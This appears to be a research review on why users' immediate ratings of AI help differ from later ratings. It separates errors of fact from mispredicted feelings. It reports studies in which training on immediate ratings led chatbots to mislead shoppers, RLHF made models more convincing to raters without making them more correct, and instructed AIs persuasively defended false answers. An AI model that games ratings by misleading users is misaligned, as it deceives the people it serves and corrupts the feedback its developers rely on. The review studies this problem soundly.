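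People's stated beliefs may not match the beliefs they act on. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants got no feedback on whether the AI was right. Those whose AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions said it made mistakes more often than those whose AI had always been right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the AI persuaded both groups about equally often on the last question. Asking "how sure are you?" may also create doubt, which would make b too low. Asking only half the users would show whether the question changes their ratings.

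An even simpler test looks only at answers that users knew to be right when they rated them, as with the wedding speech. In the surname example, ratings of such answers would later drop by 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5. This test is good at showing that mispredicted feelings exist, but it can't measure all of them because it leaves out how people feel after a wrong answer. In the example, the forecasting error is larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

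Answers that users knew to be right are easy to confuse with answers that turned out to be right. Suppose a company sorts its surname ratings by whether the answer proved correct. Ratings of right answers fall from 4.30 to 4.00, and ratings of wrong ones fall from 4.30 to 1.50. Since 40% of the answers are wrong, they contribute 1.12 of the overall 1.30 drop, and the company might conclude that errors of fact cause 86% of it. The true factual part is between 0.60 and 0.75, or about half. Mispredicted feelings affect the ratings in both groups. Among right answers, they lower ratings by 0.5, but learning the truth raises ratings by 0.2, so the net drop of 0.3 understates their effect. Among wrong answers, 1.0 of the 2.8-point drop comes from users underestimating how much a false story would bother them.

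Comparing different tasks requires no reveal. Users can check a reworded paragraph on the spot but not the origin of a surname, so a larger gap for surnames points to missing facts. The difference between the two gaps equals the factual part only if the feelings part is the same in both tasks. That is unlikely, because the help people can check most easily is often a draft, like the breakup message, and taste and mood matter most for drafts.

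Initial ratings of AI help also differ by task. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people rated an AI's help with creating something as more useful than its advice (6.52 versus 6.18), and also as clearer and more relevant. People did not rate the help again later, so the study can't show which rating would have fallen more. But the different starting points are a reason to compare how far each rating falls rather than where it ends up, and to be wary of scales on which one task already scores near the top.

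One way to separate the two causes is to have experts and novices rate the same answer. For example, a lawyer and a bus driver could rate a clause in a will that only the lawyer can see is invalid. If both are then told it is invalid, and the driver's rating falls while the lawyer's doesn't change, the driver's first rating was too high because the driver lacked that fact. But lawyers' ratings may also differ because they care about elegant drafting, have seen many more wills and probably don't need this one. Giving a lawyer's note to a random half of the novices avoids this problem, because the two groups then differ only in whether they can judge the clause.

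### Luck and hindsight

Every answer so far has been either right or wrong, but much advice has an uncertain outcome. Suppose an assistant recommends the train to the airport because it runs on time nine days out of ten, and the user travels on a day when it is late. He misses his flight and lowers his rating, although the advice was good. Neither explanation of the rating gap covers this effect, called outcome luck.

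People find it hard to ignore luck even when they know the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. When his physician chose the operation and it succeeded, the students rated the decision 0.85. When the man died, they rated the same decision −0.05. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven had also shown the bias.

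In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, people rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Similarly, a user who follows an assistant's advice not to buy a share may well rate that advice lower if the price then rises.

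Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The original students had seen both endings, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. The new participants each saw only one ending, as users of an assistant do. Among those who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error.

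Luck may cancel out in a large sample, since some users will be luckier than they had reason to expect. It won't cancel out if bad luck lowers ratings more than good luck raises them. These experiments compared success with failure, so they don't show whether it does. Luck also won't cancel out if everyone is unlucky at once, as when an assistant gives sensible investment advice the week before a crash. Researchers should therefore tell users at the reveal whether the advice was sound given what the assistant could have known, rather than how things went. They can also measure the effect of luck by taking advice that experts consider equally good and comparing the ratings of users who had good luck with those of users who had bad luck.

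Baron and Hershey accept, though, that outcomes are fair evidence when the person judging doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, they think it is reasonable to suspect that a bad decision caused it. Most users of an AI assistant can't see what information it had, so the man who missed his flight has some reason to suspect that the assistant never checked the timetable. Repeated results are better evidence still. After twenty bad restaurant recommendations, a user can judge the assistant's restaurant advice without an expert.

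Hindsight bias is a different error from outcome bias. Baron and Hershey describe the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 finding that people who know how something ended give that ending a higher probability than people who don't, even when asked to ignore what they know. Hindsight bias changes the odds that people think they would have given, while outcome bias remains even when everyone knows the exact odds.

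When measuring the rating gap, hindsight bias mainly distorts answers to questions about the past. Suppose a researcher waits until users know that a surname story was false, and only then asks how sure they had been. Users might say 70% on average instead of 90%. The factual part would then appear to be 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 rather than 0.60, and most of the gap would be wrongly attributed to mispredicted feelings. Researchers could detect this error because a belief of 70% implies an immediate rating of 3.90, but users actually gave 4.30. They can avoid it by asking for b before users learn anything about whether the story is true.

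### Changed tastes, missing users and bad news

Someone who loved an assistant's plan for a week of steak dinners may be a vegetarian by the time he rates it again. If he could have foreseen this, his mistake was projection bias. If a documentary unexpectedly changed his mind, he predicted as well as anyone could have, but the formula still counts the drop in his rating in the feelings part. To detect such changes, the researcher can show users a new plan of the same kind and quality at the later date. If they rate it lower than they rated the first plan on the day they got it, their standards have changed. This test also detects users who have become harder to impress, which is likely when assistants improve every few months.

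Dropout can create or hide a gap between the immediate and later ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recorded 182 conversations, but only 71 had both an early and a later rating. Suppose that everyone with a wrong surname answers the second survey because they are annoyed, while only half of those with a right one reply. Wrong answers then make up 57% of the replies instead of 40%, the later average falls to 2.57, and the gap appears to be 1.73 instead of 1.30. Comparing the immediate ratings of people who replied with those of people who didn't may not reveal this, since both groups may have been equally happy at first. The expert's check is more helpful because it shows whether users with wrong answers replied more often, and the researcher can then reweight the replies to match the original share of wrong answers.

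People who learn the truth may also rate the assistant lower simply because they dislike finding out that they believed something silly. If this reaction takes an extra point off the rating of everyone who learns that their answer was wrong, it lowers the average in both reveal groups by 0.4. The factual part in the top row then rises from 0.60 to 1.00, while the feelings part in the right column stays at 0.70. An experiment that only compares people who know the truth with people who don't will therefore tend to exaggerate the role of missing facts.

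A researcher can reduce the user's embarrassment by showing the verdict together with the answer, so that the user never has a chance to believe a false answer. But that user then doesn't have the same experience as an ordinary user, who does believe it. Running both this version and one that shows the verdict later would show how much of the drop in ratings comes from embarrassment. Telling people an answer was false may also hint that the researcher expects a low rating.

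### A precedent from consumer economics

Economists have faced a similar problem with lightbulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use a quarter of the electricity of traditional ones and last about eight times as long, yet many American shoppers kept buying traditional bulbs. They might not have known how much they could save, or might have disliked the light. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, gave 1,533 people a $10 budget and asked them to choose between the two kinds of bulb at 15 different relative prices. Some then read that eight years of light cost $56 with traditional bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, and took a short quiz on it. Others read facts about lightbulb sales that were irrelevant to the choice. Everyone then chose again, and one of their choices, picked at random, was carried out.

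On average, the information raised the extra amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30, from $2.90. At equal prices, it raised that bulb's share of purchases by 12 percentage points, to about 77%. So ignorance and inattention mattered, but nearly a quarter of informed people still wanted the old bulb. Allcott and Taubinsky treat the change in what people would pay as a measure of the mistakes that information can remove. This assumes that the information only corrects beliefs and attention, an assumption they call perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

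They took several precautions that would also work well for ratings of AI. To test whether people were just trying to please them, they also told some participants about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, including its mercury and slow warm-up. The effect of the information was not significantly different. Another group skipped the first round of choices and went straight to the information. Its choices matched those of people who had already chosen once, so the first round had not made people stick to their earlier answers. A study of AI help also needs a group that skips the first rating, in case that rating influences the second.

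The lightbulb study also shows why a thumbs up is a poor measure. Judged only by purchases when the bulbs were close to equal in price, the information had about the same effect as a 94-cent discount, but the valuations of people near that point had risen by $2.11. A purchase, like a thumbs up, shows only whether someone's opinion is above some threshold. If a reveal lowers a user's private opinion of an answer from 4.9 to 3.6 and she gives a thumbs up to anything above 3.5, the company will see no change. In a second experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky randomly offered information and discounts to shoppers in a real store, and the information had no significant effect on which bulbs they bought. They take this as a hint that the mistakes were smaller in the store, but they also show that purchase shares alone can't establish that.

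The $2.30 covers only mistakes that information can fix. Allcott and Taubinsky give the example of people who undervalue savings because they arrive in many small amounts, and who may still do so after seeing the total. Their experiment also didn't ask people to choose again after living with the bulbs. Some of those who still preferred the old bulb may have been right that they would hate the new light, while others might have stopped noticing it within a week.

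## Experiments that reveal or withhold the correct answer

Allcott and Taubinsky told some shoppers what a lightbulb costs to run and then let them choose again. Researchers have run similar experiments with AI assistants, telling some users but not others whether an answer was right. These experiments take a single short session, so participants don't experience how things turn out later. If a rating falls when users learn whether the answer was right, it was probably higher before because they lacked that information.

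### Shoppers who find out what they bought

The television case comes from training runs by Liang and colleagues, who then tested the resulting models on people. They recruited 200 participants online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. The participant saw three products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. She could ask the store's chatbot about that feature, ask about prices, or decide immediately, and she got a second turn for any question she had skipped. After buying a product or leaving without one, she rated her satisfaction from 1 to 5.

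Half the participants interacted with a model trained on immediate ratings. The other half interacted with one trained with simulated hindsight, in which the rater sees a model-generated outcome of the purchase before judging the service. After the first rating, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone then rated their long-term satisfaction, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes.

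| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the reveal | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is the researchers' score for each shopping trip. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying the cheapest product that meets the requirement scores 1, and buying a more expensive one that meets it scores less.

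Before the correct answer was revealed, the two models' ratings were nearly equal, with the worse model ahead by 0.05 points. A company that compared them on these immediate ratings might have picked the worse one. After the reveal, the ratings were more than a point apart.

Some buyers' ratings fell by much more than the average of 1.09 points. A failed purchase always scores −1 and everything else scores between 0 and 1, so the share of failed purchases can be roughly estimated from the mean and standard deviation of true utility. For the first model, these are −0.16 and 0.87, which means that between 47% and 52% of its customers must have bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. The same calculation gives between 6% and 15% for the second model. If only the first model's disappointed buyers changed their ratings, they lowered them by a little over two points on average.

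Immediate ratings also reflected the quality of the help better when the chatbot was more truthful. Liang and colleagues found that the second model's customers who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases (p = 0.0005), but they found no significant relationship among the first model's customers (p = 0.47). Immediate ratings may therefore be a poor way to detect a misleading assistant.

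No time passed and nobody used a product, so the revealed facts alone produced the drop. Missing facts alone can therefore cause a large rating gap. The study can't show that they cause most of the gap in ordinary use, because participants had no chance to discover that they had mispredicted their feelings. It covers only the two groups in the four-group design that rate immediately. The second rating was also partly a forecast. A buyer who had just learned that her television did have 8K was predicting that she would be happy with it, and the study would not have detected it if the television had bored her a month later.

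The requirement also came from the researchers. A participant told that she must have 8K has little else to judge the chatbot by, so the news about that feature largely determines her second rating. A real shopper might find at home that an ordinary picture looks fine, or she might be far angrier because she had spent $1,000 of her own money. People who had bought nothing rated the service twice without receiving any news. Their ratings might show the effect of simply being asked again, but they are a poor comparison group because they had chosen not to buy.

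### Training on simulated shoppers

The ratings used in training came from a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from humans. As the customer, it talked to the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy, and judged which store gave better service. The assistants were smaller models from the same family, trained on 10,000 of these comparisons per task.

As training on immediate judgments continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. In the run that used a separate preference model, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility ended at −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of these customers had bought something that failed their requirement. They would have done better to leave without buying, which scores 0. In a run that trained directly on the comparisons, without a preference model, satisfaction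 ended at 0.95 and true utility at −0.51. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses.

Training on immediate shopping ratings also made one model worse at a task outside shopping. Its accuracy at judging whether an answer to a question contained made-up information fell from 57% before the training to 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

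How much this tells us about people depends on how closely the simulated customer resembles them. Liang and colleagues checked it against human participants in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. In all ten, the simulated customer chose the store that most people preferred, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are few, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed. The simulated customers also seem to have been easier to please, since human shoppers gave the model trained on immediate ratings only 3.74, although they were talking to a different model than the simulated customers were.

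A bigger limitation is that a simulated customer cannot become disappointed later. Its instructions also tied satisfaction to accuracy, giving the lowest score to misleading or incorrect information and the highest to clear, accurate and helpful information. The training runs could therefore produce errors about facts but not mispredicted feelings. They are good evidence that training on immediate ratings can make false answers more common, but they don't show how the effect of mispredicted feelings compares with that of answers users cannot check.

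Human raters had already shown a similar weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers that models produced before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18.3 points for computer programs. The models had become more convincing to the raters but no better at the tasks. Those models are now old, but later experiments show that newer ones can defend a false answer even more persistently.

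### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

The shoppers dealt with a chatbot once, but people who use the same assistant for months have many chances to find out how good it is. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this from repeated use. Students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

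The third of their four experiments is the cleanest, because the researchers randomly assigned students to see or not see the correct answer after each conversation. They used only the AIs that had always been right or always wrong. For the last conversation, they chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

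| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record made a large difference when students got feedback, and they became much warier of an AI that had misled them. It made no significant difference without feedback (p = 0.35). But feedback did not protect students when a previously accurate AI gave a wrong answer. After seeing the AI proved right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer. They still couldn't check the new answer, so they relied on the AI's past accuracy, which works only as long as the AI stays accurate.

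Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Some students in the same experiment got only a single line from the AI stating which answer was correct, and 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Students were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence. Even among students who had been told that the AI was wrong four times in a row, 61% adopted its answer. Across all groups, average confidence on this question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. For the rating gap, this means the AI made users more confident in their answers without making them more likely to be right.

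Knowledge offers some protection against false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record couldn't affect the comparison. Among students who were 50% sure of their own answer, the AI was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. Among those who were 90% sure, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they will often be in the same position as the students who were 50% sure.

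Students who rejected a false answer did not learn to distrust the AI. In the third experiment, students who got no feedback accepted 48% of the false answers they initially disagreed with, compared with 81% of the true ones. By the last conversation, they were still following the always-wrong AI as readily as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

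People also trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, American adults talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant who had the same instructions to persuade them. When participants and their advisers disagreed in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time and human advisers did so 50% of the time. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5, the model in the earlier experiments, had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer to one of the same questions. GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4.5 but made more misleading statements. Both models were following instructions, so these figures show how well they can defend a falsehood, not how often they would do so with an ordinary user.

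### Ratings of an assistant whose mistakes go unmentioned

Following advice is different from rating it, but Jones and colleagues also asked students for ratings at the end of each session. Students said how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation, from 1 to 7, and how often the adviser had said something incorrect. Ratings given without feedback were like immediate ratings, and those given with feedback were like later ones, although no time had passed.

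The first two experiments had the same design, except that only the first gave feedback. Comparing their ratings therefore gives a rough idea of the effect of revealing the correct answer.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Would follow its advice: without feedback | Would follow its advice: with feedback | Often incorrect: without feedback | Often incorrect: with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
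| Always right | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Always wrong | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Students who knew the answers were 1.4 points less willing to follow the advice of the AI that was always wrong than those who did not. That difference is about a quarter of the scale's range, similar to the drop among Liang and colleagues' shoppers. The agreement is partly luck, since the tasks and questions differed, but both results suggest that revealing the correct answer can lower ratings substantially when an assistant is often wrong.

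The AI that was right half the time scored 3.9 in both experiments. Students with feedback thought it made more mistakes but were no less willing to follow it. The always-right AI scored slightly lower with feedback, perhaps because it argued for a wrong answer in about half of the final conversations and students with feedback then found out. These comparisons are rough because each experiment had about 125 students split among three groups, and the two took place at different times.

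The second experiment also suggests that students noticed more than their ratings showed. Even without feedback, they reported fewer mistakes by the AI that was always right, but they were not significantly more willing to follow its advice. A user may therefore suspect that an assistant is often wrong and still rate it nearly as highly as a good one.

The third experiment, which used random assignment, supports the main pattern. When students had feedback, they rated the always-right AI as more reliable and more likeable than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, the AI's accuracy did not significantly affect either rating. It affected only how persuasive the AI seemed and how strongly students suspected that the AI had been instructed to mislead them.

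In this experiment, how much students liked the AI depended on what they knew about its mistakes. A company may therefore be unable to separate the two causes by asking one question about accuracy and another about liking, then treating a fall in liking as a change of feelings. Someone who learns that an assistant misled him may like it less without having mispredicted anything about himself.

In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, ratings of GPT-5 depended strongly on its record. People's willingness to follow its advice averaged 5.4 when it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 4.0 when it had been right in two. The corresponding ratings for human advisers were 4.3 and 3.8, a difference that was not significant.

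None of these experiments had people rate the same help twice, so they don't measure a rating gap directly. The students also earned nothing for correct answers and had no personal stake in whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball. They might have been more careful with advice about their own money or health.

### Unable to check, or unwilling

Money makes people more careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions on which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Participants could always say that they didn't know, but with access to the AI they almost stopped doing so. Instead, they gave wrong answers and felt more confident about them. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that their "I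 don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and their accuracy from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and got more answers right. Much of the AI's effect remained, but Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to, and that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. Advice from other people usually has less influence. In earlier research they cite, people moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two opinions would have been more accurate.

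Some raters could check an answer but don't try, which complicates the idea of unverifiable correctness. A shopper might find her television's resolution on the manufacturer's website in a minute, whereas someone who asks where his surname comes from may have nowhere to look. If both rate a wrong answer highly and lower their ratings when they learn the truth, researchers who reveal the correct answer will attribute both drops to missing facts, even though the shopper mainly lacked a reason to check.

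Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own responses but did not ask them to rate the AI. Confidence still matters for ratings because overconfidence creates the factual part of the gap. Confidence was 76% and accuracy was 9%, a difference of 67 percentage points. If users expect a wrong answer to leave them two points less satisfied than a right one, as in the surname example, the factual part would be 0.67 × 2 = 1.34 points.

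However, the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong. If an assistant were instead right 90% of the time and its users were 95% sure of its answers, the factual part would be only 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 points. The same caution applies to the shoppers, half of whom dealt with a model whose training had rewarded false claims, and to the students, many of whom talked to an AI instructed to argue for wrong answers. These experiments show what happens when an assistant is wrong and users don't know it. Predicting the gap in ordinary use also requires knowing how often ordinary answers are wrong and how much users overestimate them.

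### When a false answer beats no answer

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that users who become better at spotting false answers would stop approving of them, as they would if missing facts were the whole problem. The researchers showed 599 American adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI response. Some responses were correct and others were false versions that the researchers had prepared. Most groups also saw two or four refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of every response that wasn't a refusal.

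Participants rated false answers as 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones on average, and about 0.75 points less satisfying. But they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38, which implies about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals without an explanation scored just over 1.2.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends only partly on perceived accuracy, because people also value getting a definite answer. They warn that RLHF could therefore teach a model to guess when it is uncertain. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One response is the wrong answer, "State College", and the other is that the model is not confident enough to answer. The user may choose the first even if they suspect it is wrong.

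A less troubling explanation is that participants did not know for certain which answers were false, although they rated those answers as less accurate. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.5 overall, so false answers must have received about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks an answer has a fair chance of being right can sensibly prefer it to no answer. If participants had learned which answers were false, their satisfaction might have fallen sharply. A drop of two points, like the one estimated for the disappointed shoppers, would put satisfaction with false answers at about 1, slightly below satisfaction with unexplained refusals. The study did not include a reveal followed by a second rating, so it can't show whether participants would still prefer false answers to refusals once they knew.

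The participants could partly tell false answers from correct ones, but a model trained on their ratings would still learn to guess when it didn't know. Better detection would widen the gap between the ratings of correct and false answers, but it would have to improve a great deal before refusals were rated higher than guesses.

If some users still preferred the false answer after learning the truth, their ratings wouldn't fall. Anyone who wants accurate assistants would consider their approval misplaced, but a developer who compared immediate and later ratings would miss it because it wouldn't add to the gap between them.

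Participants disliked refusals, but this doesn't mean that people dislike honesty in general. Liang and colleagues' more truthful chatbot lost only 0.05 points on immediate ratings. When it reported that no television in the store had 8K, the shopper could go elsewhere, whereas "I'm unable to answer that question" gives the user no useful information. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant change.

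The penalty for refusing also depended on what people were rating. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the AI overall at the end of the session, ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though some participants had seen it refuse more than a fifth of the questions. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher. A developer who collects a rating for each answer would therefore push a model away from refusing, but might see almost no reason to with only one rating per session. Participants also rated the refusing AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that answered everything.

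## Studies comparing expected feelings with later feelings

To detect mispredicted feelings, researchers need to let time pass without revealing anything, the opposite of what the experiments with shoppers and students did. Ideally, people would read an AI's answer, predict how they would feel about it in a month, and report how they felt a month later. No published study of AI help appears to have done exactly this. Some researchers asked people to predict how a conversation would make them feel, then measured how they felt right after it. Others asked for a rating at the end of a session and again days or weeks later, but not for a prediction.

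### People who expected too little from a chatbot

A friendly chat contains few claims that anyone needs to check, so if people mispredict how it will make them feel, false answers are a less likely cause. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI but believed it was human. Beforehand, participants predicted how lonely and how connected to others the activity would make them feel. Afterwards, they answered the same questions about how they actually felt. The table combines the two answers into one score out of 100, with higher scores meaning lonelier.

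| Activity | Expected | Felt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 43.6 | 34.5 | −9.1 |
| Chatting with an AI believed to be human | 37.7 | 25.6 | −12.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 | −8.2 |
| Chatting with another person | 36.3 | 32.9 | −3.4 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 | +2.5 (not significant) |

People underestimated how much the AI would do for them by 0.47 standard deviations. An error in this direction would not produce a positive rating gap.

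Part of this error may come from participants misjudging the chatbot rather than their own feelings. They made their predictions before talking to it, and about a third had never used a chatbot. They may have imagined a duller conversation than the one they had, which would be misconstrual. But people made nearly as large an error about YouTube, which most of them presumably knew well, so unfamiliar technology can't be the whole explanation. The largest error, in the group that mistook the AI for a person, is the least reliable. It comes from only 32 people, because the analysis left out the 63% who guessed it was an AI, and those who were fooled may have had unusually good conversations.

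De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the error lasts. In April 2024, 246 people imagined talking to an AI companion every day for a week and predicted their loneliness before and after each chat. Another 314 people had the chats, this time with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The first group predicted an average drop of 4.37 points per chat, and the second group's loneliness fell by 5.91. The gap of 1.54 points is a tenth of a standard deviation, and it was not significant on any single day. It was significant when the researchers pooled all seven days (p = 0.003), but not when they accounted for repeated answers from the same person (p = 0.174). They suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised people's expectations in the meantime. If so, much of the earlier error was about what chatbots can do, and people corrected it as they learned more about chatbots.

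An immediate rating also comes later than these predictions, which De Freitas and colleagues' participants made before the chat. A user who has just finished a chat already knows how pleasant it was and only has to guess how he will feel about it later. The participants reported their feelings as soon as the chat ended, and none of them rated the same conversation twice.

### Support from the listener people wanted

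The clearest case of people expecting too much involves human listeners. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said how much support they would expect from an AI and from a human stranger. They then chose which one to talk to, but the researchers ignored the choice and assigned partners at random. Participants were told which partner they had and exchanged messages with it for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners and AIs had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, participants rated the support they had received.

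| Wanted | Got | People | Received minus expected support, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | AI | 529 | +0.91 |
| Human | Human | 157 | −0.38 |
| AI | Human | 258 | +0.12 (not significant) |

The AI gave people more support than they had expected, even when they had wanted a human. Those who wanted a human and got one were disappointed. Expecting too much could produce a positive rating gap, but this error concerns help from humans and may also be misconstrual. Someone who pictures an attentive stranger and gets a slow typist from an online survey panel has misjudged the stranger rather than his own feelings.

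Choosing can also cause disappointment, even when people's expectations are right on average. Suppose some people expect too much of human listeners and others too little. Those who expect too much are more likely to choose a human, so the people who choose humans will be disappointed on average. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant for five holiday plans and picks the one that looks best is more likely to pick one he overrates, so his rating may fall after the holiday even if his forecasts have no general bias. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who chose the AI and got it still received more support than they expected, so low expectations of AI must have outweighed any such effect.

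Participants expected listeners to judge them more than the listeners seemed to, by 1.02 standard deviations for humans and 0.50 for the AI.

Among people who talked to the AI, those who had wanted an AI rated its empathy higher and enjoyed the conversation more than those who had wanted a human. When a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups (p = 0.98). An immediate rating therefore partly reflects whether the user wanted help from an AI. A user can have that preference without being mistaken about the answer or about their future feelings.

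### Predicting one thing and reporting another

Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that some apparent forecasting errors arise because researchers ask one question first and a different one later. When a researcher asks students how happy they would be in general two months after a breakup, most will imagine how they would feel while thinking about the breakup. Two months after the breakup, the researcher asks how happy they are without mentioning it, and they answer while thinking about other things.

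An invented example shows how large the resulting error can look. Suppose the man who sent the breakup message predicts that his mood will be 3 points lower than usual. It is 3 points lower during the fifth of the time he spends thinking about his former girlfriend and normal otherwise, so on average it is 0.6 points below usual. A researcher who asks how he feels about the breakup will find no error, while one who asks how happy he is these days will find an error of 2.4 points.

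Levine and her colleagues had people predict, and later report, how they felt about an event and how they felt in general. The event was an election in one study and an exam grade in another. People accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and later reported them with no mention of the event. Explaining the question more clearly reduced the error.

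Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the impact bias is real, and disputed the critics' new experiments and their reading of earlier research. Later evidence is mixed. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019), Lench, Levine and colleagues followed students who had received exam grades and Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than how often they would feel them or what their overall mood would be.

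The dispute is partly about what counts as a mistake. The man in the example correctly predicted how he would feel when he thought about the breakup, but he forgot that he would spend most of his time thinking about other things. A psychologist can call that a misread question or focalism. If he stayed in a bad relationship because he expected to be miserable all day, he made a real error that affected his life, however he read the question.

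De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment avoids the main problem that Levine's group described. Participants answered questions about one particular activity, in the same words before and after, with only 15 minutes in between. People should forecast well under those conditions, yet they were off by about half a standard deviation, which a change of question can't explain. However, the researchers excluded 305 of 601 people for failing comprehension checks. About three quarters of these had failed to recognize that they had first predicted their feelings and then reported them. The researchers think this was because participants had also answered questions about their current loneliness before the chat. The results held when the researchers put these people back in.

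Studies comparing immediate and later ratings of AI help need to name the help and use the same wording both times. "How satisfied are you with the message the assistant wrote for you on Tuesday?" can be asked on Tuesday and again a month later. Comparing Tuesday's five-star rating with a general well-being questionnaire a month later would create an apparent error even if the user was still delighted with the message. But repeating the question reminds the user of the message, so it measures how he feels about the help when he thinks about it, not how much it matters to him the rest of the time.

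### The same help rated again two weeks later

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) describes a trial in which employed adults set three goals for the coming month. Some talked for about 20 minutes with "Leon", a career coach based on Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on similar subjects, and a control group only typed in their goals. All of them rated how likely they were to recommend the system to a friend, from 0 to 10, that day and again two weeks later. Between the two ratings, nobody told them anything new about the quality of the help.

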